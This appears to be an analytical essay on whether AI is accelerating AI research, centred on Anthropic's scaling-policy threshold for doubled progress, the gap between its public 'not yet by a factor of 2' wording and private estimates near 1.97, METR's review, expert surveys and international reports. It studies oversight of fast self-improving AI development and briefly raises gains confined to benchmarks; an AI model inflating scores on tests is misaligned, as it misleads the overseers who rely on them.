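Each side has accused the other of believing what suits it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that people working on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by admitting a 2% or 3% risk. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. Both suspicions are plausible, but neither is evidence about whether AI can do open-ended research.

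If someone's motive would lead them to make a claim whether or not it was true, hearing the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. By Bayes' rule, the listener should then keep their earlier probability rather than lower it. A motive can count against a claim only indirectly, for instance when someone with a strong motive to find good evidence offers only weak evidence.

Motives matter even less when readers can check an argument for themselves. When Cotra spoke to Narayanan, she worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded the adversarial collaboration. She now works at METR. Neither job affects whether her calculation of a tenfold labour uplift follows from its assumptions, and anyone who doubts its equal weights for labour and compute can try others. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement for its guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the main reasons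 for that guess.

In a 2026 essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that scientific institutions exist partly because everyone has biases and conflicts of interest. Preregistration, reproducibility and peer review are easier to verify than personal virtue, and they help people with different priors agree on where the strongest evidence lies. They are also slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. She thinks AI research can reach consensus much faster, but fears that it may still come too late.

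## How Anthropic reported its own acceleration

Before METR estimated a factor of two, Anthropic had made it a threshold in its safety policy, which calls for stronger precautions if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2.1, but only 2.1 would meet the threshold. During 2026 the company described its acceleration in a risk report, documents accompanying new models, its share-offering document and a letter to Parliament, and its wording varied considerably.

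### What the threshold means

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, lists several AI capabilities that call for stronger precautions. One is the ability to replace large teams of leading researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, which probably suits its models best and is easier to assess.

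Anthropic's models would meet this threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it met after a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as "the rate we'd expect", and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI.
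2. It is plausible that automation of research is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The first condition concerns the pace of progress itself, so doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to meet it. Anthropic clarified this definition in April, after readers pointed out that the original wording could be clearer.

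Several words still need interpretation. "Extended" progress covers at least three model generations, but a generation could mean a major version or every new release. Suppose a company's models, released three months apart, gained 2, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 1 points. Their average pace was 10 points a year, but the fastest three consecutive releases gained 10 points in nine months, or 13.3 a year. A new pace of 20 points a year is double the average but only 1.5 times the pace of the fastest stretch.

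The baseline should also exclude periods when AI was already helping significantly. Anthropic says Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before its coding agent became available in February 2025. METR's baseline, however, runs until October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research that summer, the baseline is somewhat too fast and METR's estimate of the acceleration is somewhat too low.

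"The rate we'd expect" is the most ambiguous phrase. Anthropic more likely meant the pace it would have expected from earlier trends than the pace without AI's help. The
second reading would make the second condition nearly pointless, since any doubling relative to a world without AI would be due to AI by definition. On that reading, METR's figures for October fall short of a doubling, because they imply that AI multiplied the pace by only about 1.7. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI.

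To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, but AI's role in it need only be plausible. The speed-up may have come from a training method that Anthropic adopted late, as nostalgebraist suggests. That would keep Anthropic below the threshold only if the method explained the speed-up so well that a substantial role for AI became implausible. Confusingly, when Anthropic introduces the test, it describes acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation, which is a higher standard.

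### What follows from crossing it

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, which AI would search for problems.

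The recommendations are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither its own employees nor even state-backed groups could use or steal them to cause one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone. But it promises to delay development as needed to meet such a standard if it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

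Outside review is the most concrete consequence. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version. It must also ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are reasonable.

However, only Anthropic can determine that the threshold has been met. The responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. An outsider's conclusion that Anthropic has crossed the threshold doesn't trigger these commitments, and neither does a private admission that it may have.

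### The February report

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

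The small sample was part of the problem. If a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher and all 20 say no, up to about 14% of all staff might still say yes, at the 95% confidence level. METR also objected to the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which matters more in a small survey because the missing person could be the only one who disagreed.

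METR's objection to the reasoning mattered more for what came later. Anthropic had argued mainly that its models could not fully automate research. But AI could speed research up substantially well before it could fully automate it, and METR thought this could contribute to the same danger. A survey only about whether models can replace researchers could show no change even if the company's pace of research doubled.

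METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Since the model's release, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to publish other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. It reviewed both the original report and changes that Anthropic planned to make in response, and advised readers to use the review of the original.

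### The August report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, which ran to 186 pages and assessed models as of 15 July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once such tests are saturated, a company has to rely more on other evidence, such as how much faster its research is going.

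Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not believe it had doubled the speed. According to Brinsa, the public text read "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR later read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

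METR is right about this. If the true acceleration is equally likely to be above or below 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that it exceeds two. If Anthropic had good reason to think the indicator overestimated it, and its best guess was 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%. "Not yet" could have been the company's honest best guess in either case, but readers would take it to mean that a doubling was much less likely than either figure.

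In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". It also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The two conclusions are compatible because a doubled pace matters mostly because of what it may lead to. A model can help people improve the next model twice as fast without being able to cause a catastrophe itself.

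However, METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold as a whole, whereas the policy uses that word only for AI's role and requires that Anthropic observe or expect the doubling itself. Anthropic could therefore have accepted METR's conclusion in August and still maintained, under its own rules, that it had not met the threshold.

### Three later readings

Three more judgments about whether Anthropic had met the threshold appeared in the first week of November. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR implied in its review that Anthropic might already have met it by mid-July. Cotra concluded from a separate METR assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

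| Reading | Period | Measure | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | Mid-July | AI's effect on the speed of research | Best guess |
| Anthropic's private risk report | Mid-July | The same, with a central estimate just below 2 | Best guess, with crossing a factor of 2 "plausible" |
| METR's review | Mid-July | Anthropic's private data, including an indicator at 1.97 | Plausible |
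| Share-offering document | Near future | None in the words Cotra quotes | "May" |
| Cotra | October | METR's judgement of about twice the old pace | Probably crossed |

The share-offering document differs mainly in its standard of proof. When companies warn investors that something "may" happen, they can mean anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. "Imminently" makes the warning stronger, but it also implies that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the policy, under which expecting a doubling is enough to meet the first condition. Anthropic had therefore already met that condition if it expected a doubling soon, but not if it thought one merely possible.

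Cotra's conclusion depends more on the baseline. She correctly restates the test as twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, but METR compared October 2026 with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period it thought might have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than that average, twice the average would be only about 1.7 times the fastest pace.

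Descriptions of METR's baseline have also become less precise. The baseline period was considerably longer than a year, but Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A comparison with October 2025 alone could give a different answer.

Another difficulty for Cotra is that Anthropic's policy refers to aggregate capabilities, whereas METR's finding covers well-specified tasks. If Anthropic's models had improved at messier work only 1.5 times as fast as before, a fair average would fall below two. Cotra's claim about the cause is better supported, because METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration easily meets a standard of plausibility. Her conclusion is a reasonable reading of the policy, but the doubling itself is still in doubt, because METR would not have been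 surprised by an acceleration by a factor of only 1.3.

Anthropic published other figures in between. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 in the document that came with Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and one of about 1.7 in the document for a Haiku model. An acceleration of 1.8 would be consistent with "at least 1.5", "about 1.7" and "not yet by a factor of 2". But a reader who saw only the first estimate might assume 1.5, and one who saw only the share-offering document might assume more than 2.

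In its letter to the parliamentary committee on 4 December, Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. It thereby came close to accepting both conditions, though White did not mention the threshold. Anthropic could still consider itself below the threshold by pointing to a faster earlier period, to work that METR's finding doesn't cover, or to a factor slightly under two.

### Why the public and private wording differed

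Confidentiality probably explains some of the difference. Anthropic's policy lets it remove trade secrets and details of how it trains models from the public version of a risk report, and the figures from which METR calculated 1.97 may well have been sensitive. But the admission that the factor might exceed two would not have helped a competitor build anything. Anthropic also let METR publish the admission in its review when it could have had it removed, so either the admission was never very sensitive or it had become less so by November.

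Anthropic may also have said "not yet" out of caution. It suspected that its estimate was too high, and it would have looked careless if it had announced a doubling and then withdrawn it. But in a safety report, warning too early is more cautious than warning too late. Anthropic also commits in the policy to making its risk reports "direct, candid, and informative", and giving the central estimate along with its doubts about it would have met that commitment better.

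Anthropic has commercial reasons both to emphasize its acceleration and to play it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share-offering document that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept this would welcome signs of acceleration. He also thinks the company plays down the dangers and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. A company with both aims might tell investors that the threshold is close and say in its risk reports that it has not yet been reached, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

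Anthropic also had a procedural reason to stay below the threshold, since crossing it could have made outside review compulsory. But it gave METR the private report as part of an investigation that began two days before the public version appeared. A company determined to hide its doubts about the factor of two is unlikely to have done that. The wording looks more like the result of turning an uncertain estimate into a yes-or-no answer and choosing the more comfortable answer. Commercial interest may have influenced that choice, but there is no direct evidence of this.

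Anthropic's explanations address METR's assessment but not the August wording. McCandlish said that the size of AI's effect is hard to determine, which would have been a good reason to publish the uncertainty in August.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

The journalist Kelsey Piper has called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks Congress should ask for the full METR report and everything else Anthropic and Dario Amodei know about the matter. Unlike METR's access, a subpoena would not depend on Anthropic's consent.

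Liam Byrne's request for a confidential copy also depends on Anthropic's agreement. Byrne (2026) wrote that the company's refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's policy also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request an external review of any risk report, whether or not Anthropic thinks it has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and urges it to do so next time. Under the present rules, Anthropic's own view of whether it has crossed the threshold determines whether anyone outside must check that view. A request from the trust would remove this circularity.

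Anthropic suggests in the policy that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences may be sensible. A threshold at 1.5, for example, would have drawn attention while the estimate was still well short of two. But Anthropic would be just as tempted to report 1.48 as "not yet" unless it also published a range.

These proposals probably wouldn't settle how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but they would let outsiders check whether its public statements match its private estimates, which takes much less technical judgement. Anthropic could also write that its estimate was just under two, and might be too low or too high, without revealing any training methods.

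Faster disclosure would help too. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as they were up to 30 days earlier. A change that comes just after one report's cut-off date could go unreported for about seven months, unless Anthropic decides that a new model poses significantly greater risks and publishes a separate analysis. The public learned on 5 November what Anthropic had written privately by mid-August, a delay of 83 days. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in those 83 days as they used to in about five and a half months.

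## What expert surveys and official reports do with disagreement

In August, Anthropic had to put one uncertain estimate into words, whereas survey organisers and the writers of official reports have to summarise the views of dozens or hundreds of people who disagree. They can take a median or another average, negotiate a text that everyone will sign, or describe the range of views. METR combined these approaches by giving the judgement of most of its team, a range around it and a note that members disagreed.

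### Medians, texts and ranges

Suppose half of a 100-member panel expects some milestone in 2028 and the other half expects it in 2060. The median is conventionally the midpoint between the two middle answers, 2044, which nobody chose. A government that prepared for 2044 would be 16 years late if the early camp is right and 16 years early if the late camp is right. The median is also unstable, because a single member switching camps would move it to 2028 or 2060.

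The mean is also 2044, and one such move changes it by only about four months. But one extreme answer can change a mean a lot, as with the Slack polls at Anthropic, which is a good reason to prefer medians in most surveys.

Averaging probabilities keeps more of the disagreement. If everyone in the early camp gives the milestone an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and everyone in the late camp gives it 5%, the average is about 43%, so a government would know to take 2030 seriously. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is also a respectable method, gives 31% for the same answers. Either average can be too cautious if people have different evidence. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 80%, someone who had seen both sets of evidence should be at 94%.

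Negotiated texts tend to be vague. If one author thinks AI progress may slow, another expects it to continue and a third expects it to speed up, they can all accept a sentence saying that it could do any of the three. That sentence rules out very little, although it isn't biased towards slow progress. Readers also can't tell from it whether the authors are evenly split or nearly all expect the same thing.

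A range has the same problem unless it comes with a rough count of the people who hold each view. "Between 2028 and 2060" describes the divided panel, but also one where 98 members say 2040, one says 2028 and one says 2060. It can help to ask people what they would conclude from the same hypothetical evidence. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to do this. Their answers can separate disagreement about whether something will happen from disagreement about what would follow if it did, although 18 people are too few to represent a field.

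### The Forecasting Research Institute's timelines survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 adversarial collaboration, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute also surveys the public for comparison. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament.

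The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
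2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. So 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The dates 2039 and 2065 describe how unsure a typical expert is, rather than how far experts differ from one another. A summary like this could therefore also be misleading if the panel were split into two confident camps.

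Forecasters also had to predict how their fellow panellists would judge the technology. The panel's first survey had included a similar question, which asked what share of panellists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these shares as probabilities, and corrected this after critics pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the fastest scenario assigns zero probability to a majority choosing it. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

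The panel's dates look very late next to those of the AI Futures Project, but the milestones differ.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
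| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

A superhuman AI researcher has to master only one occupation, while AGI in the institute's sense has to master all the mainly non-physical ones. Someone could therefore consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI in 2045, especially if they agree with Narayanan that AI has to learn many skills inside real organisations. The requirements for a commercial product, a limited cost and a majority of the panel could each delay the institute's date further. The panel also answered six months before METR published its study of Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates much earlier afterwards.

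The last row is harder to reconcile with the panel's forecasts. Beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as difficult as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional, yet the median LEAP answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The cost limit, the panel's vote and six months of news probably explain part of the gap. The rest looks like real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

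Comparing the panel's answers with its earlier ones avoids some of these problems, provided that the same people answer both times. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* points out, an aggregate forecast can move just because different people are forecasting. The institute therefore compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

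The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

### Anthropic's comparison of its staff and the public

In October, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. In August, 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of an online survey panel predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it for that task. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

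The two groups largely agreed on which tasks AI could already do, but their expectations for 2030 were far apart.

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
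| A task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The last row shows that people don't fully agree even about the present. They may agree that AI can do a task as well as an expert but still differ over how much time it saves them.

The percentages for a Nobel-level discovery are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee thought such a discovery by 2030 was 55% likely, they might all say yes, and the result would be 100%. The public figure also excludes people who answered "don't know", an option that 12% to 21% chose, depending on the question. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees had no such option, though they could skip questions. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the public figure rose to 44%.

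Anthropic also put each person's answers into its own economic model. The median implied growth rate for the US economy in 2030 was 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among employees. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. However, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups probably share a view of how the labour market works but have had different experiences of AI.

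That seems plausible, since Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day. But people who expect little from AI are also less likely to work there, and the survey can't separate the two effects or show which group is right about 2030.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a regular scientific report on general-purpose AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The interim version, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, was open about disagreement among its experts. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* noted that they differed about how AI would develop and even about what it could do at the time.

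More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, but Bengio and colleagues write that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore had less control than they have over the main summaries of UN climate reports, which they approve line by line.

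The report found that AI was still improving, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. A passage quoted in *AI Safety* (2026) states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report found that progress could slow, plateau or accelerate between now and 2030. Its main example of what might cause dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up AI research.

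The contributors include Davidson, who thinks an intelligence explosion might or might not happen, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. All four could accept the sentence that progress might slow, plateau or accelerate, but readers learn little from it about how likely each outcome is or how many contributors expect it.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and a shorter "Key Update" followed that October. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that no single annual report could keep up with the field. Updates between editions shorten the delay, but they don't make it easier for a hundred experts to agree on what will happen next.

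### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in 2025 to document both consensus and disagreement. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacities, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Their preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This disclaimer lets members with different views sign the same report, but readers can't tell from it which points any of them rejected.

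The UN panel describes the pace of AI progress with varying confidence. In the executive summary, it calls progress rapid and "in some areas accelerating". In the introduction, it states more firmly that measurements show accelerating capabilities, but in a later chapter it calls progress only "potentially accelerating". The weaker phrase appears beside Epoch AI's chart of the 2024 acceleration in the best ECI scores, though there are reasons to be cautious about such a chart. The report could therefore be cited for either a firm or a tentative claim that progress is accelerating.

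On AI research, the panel cites a test in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. It warns that these results are a minimum because models have since improved. It also cites a report that AI generates 75% of developers' new code, and describes a feedback loop that "some forecasters expect" will speed up progress. It doesn't say how many forecasters expect this or what the others think. The panel lists self-improving agents as a possible long-term development but gives no date.

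Its treatment of economic forecasts is much more informative. It reports estimates of less than 1% extra productivity over ten years alongside projections of 5% to 7% extra output. It also includes a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. In a large survey the panel cites, the median economist forecast productivity growth of 1.2% a year to 2030, or 1.9% to 2% if AI progress was rapid. Most of the disagreement about the economy was among people considering the same AI scenario, so learning how fast AI will improve would not resolve most of it.

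The panel's members kept some strong warnings in the text they agreed on. They wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio's own warning, in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is only slightly stronger. He said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

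Agreement between the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. Bengio leads both, and the computer scientists Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir contributed to both.

### Do consensus reports understate fast change?

Critics could argue that consensus reports understate fast change because they take so long to write and need so many people to agree. Estimates for programming tasks support the point about writing time. In February, the International AI Safety Report said that AI could reliably complete tasks of about half an hour. By 20 April, when the LEAP survey opened, METR's longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview, with a horizon of three hours and six minutes. If "reliably" means something close to 80% success, METR's longest horizon was about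 six times the report's figure within three months. Part of the difference may come from changes that METR made to its test in January.

The need for agreement is a weaker explanation, because LEAP's forecasters answered separately and also expected slower progress. Their median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had passed the public's forecast and come close to the other two. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon only by 2030, but AI would reach it in early 2027 if horizons kept doubling every seven months, METR's original estimate of the doubling time.

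Reports can also miss evidence that companies keep private. One of Anthropic's internal indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 for its models as of mid-July, but the public didn't learn this until November. A panel reporting in September would have missed that figure unless Anthropic had shared it, even if the panel's members didn't have to agree.

Supporters of consensus reports could reply that they protect readers from vivid claims that turn out to be wrong. Employment is the best recent example. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a business survey expected AI to reduce staff numbers at their organisations over the following year. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14% reported such a reduction in 2026. The median respondent expected no cut, which was correct for most organisations. Even so, the share expecting reductions over the next year has risen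 to 39%.

Summaries can also make a panel sound bolder than it was. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a post about when LEAP's forecasters expected AI to outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the full report differed greatly from the post. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business depends on human superforecasters, but anyone can check its complaint against the full report, which the institute also published.

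In these cases, reports and panels lagged behind what AI could do in tests, while many businesses overestimated how soon it would reduce their staff. This fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that organisations change more slowly than AI improves. But these few cases can't establish a general rule, and none tests the panel's date of 2050.

A partial test is coming soon. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. The meeting is three months after the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

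## How to test a claim about AI acceleration

"AI has doubled the speed of AI progress" is an easy way to shorten METR's finding about Anthropic. Someone who comes across a sentence like this can test it with six questions:

1. What has sped up, and compared with which period?
2. What results do other reasonable analyses give?
3. How much of the change did AI cause?
4. What would have to be true for the change to continue?
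5. What evidence did the people behind the claim withhold?
6. What result would count against the claim?

### The six questions applied

METR estimated how fast one company's models were improving at well-specified tasks, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. "AI progress" could also mean the whole industry's progress, for which METR's ratio is 1.4, or progress at every kind of work, which nobody has measured. Forecasts can vary widely with the definition used. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Even though the pilot survey in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of effective compute over two years, some participants seem to have understood it differently.

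The second question is about the analyst's choices, such as when the new trend begins. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates from the spring. If the new trend begins at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it begins one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. The larger figure depends heavily on the jump to Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend.

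Even if all of METR's figures are right, AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by only about 1.7, because METR attributes only part of the increase to AI.

Many readers will assume that the speed-up will continue or grow, though the sentence contains no forecast. Continued speed-up would require better models to keep adding to researchers' output, companies to have enough compute to test the extra ideas, and skill at well-specified tasks to carry over to choosing what to research. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on all three.

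Anthropic withheld METR's main reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR at least described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers know where they have to trust it. Companies often leave out more. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* pointed out that Google's announcement of the operating system built by agents didn't define human intervention or give the number of attempts the agents needed. The number matters because an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

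The last question identifies claims that nothing could refute. Someone might take faster progress as proof that AI is helping, and slower progress as proof that ideas have become so hard to find that only AI keeps research going. Either could be true, but a person who accepts both in advance can't learn from Anthropic's next scores. A better answer is that the claim would lose support if Anthropic's pace fell back to its old level while its researchers used AI more than ever.

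The sentence could then become:

In October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Relying partly on non-public evidence, METR guesses that AI caused most of the speedup.

A shorter version for a headline could be "AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic". This omits the number but would still be right at the low end of METR's range.

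### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations of Anthropic's scores lead to different expectations for the next year. AI-driven acceleration may be compounding, a training method may have reached Anthropic late, the baseline may have been unusually slow, or the gains may be limited to benchmarks.

The slopes above give rough predictions for Anthropic's own index. If the pace stays at 28.8 points a year, scores will rise by about 29 points. If the pace grows by another factor of 1.86 over the year, they will rise by about 40 points, and if it drops back to 15.5 points a year, they will rise by about 16. In the table, an asterisk marks a prediction that doesn't distinguish between explanations, because at least one other explanation allows the same result.

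| Explanation | Anthropic's scores | Other companies' scores | Work outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding AI-driven acceleration | Rise by about 40 points, with the pace still increasing* | Speed up once rivals have models as good as Anthropic's* | Open-ended research improves faster than in 2026 |
| Late-arriving training method | Rise by 29 points or fewer* | No new change at OpenAI, which adopted the method in 2024* | Improves, mostly where answers are easy to check* |
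| Slow baseline | Rise by about 29 points* | No change* | Improves at about the pace of 2026* |
| Gains confined to benchmarks | Almost any result* | Almost any result* | Improves far less than the scores do |

Most of the predictions have an asterisk, partly because training aimed at benchmarks could produce almost any pattern of scores. Only work outside benchmarks can test whether such training explains a result. If other evidence rules it out, the first two columns become much more useful. A gain of 40 points at Anthropic would then favour compounding over a late method or a slow baseline.

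It will take time to tell a constant pace from a compounding one. After six months, a constant pace would have added 14.4 points and a compounding pace 16.9, and that 2.5-point gap is no larger than a plausible error in a single model's score. After a year the gap would be 11 points. A deliberate slowdown, which Amodei has called for, would flatten the trend whatever caused the earlier rise, so we could then learn little about the cause from a low score.

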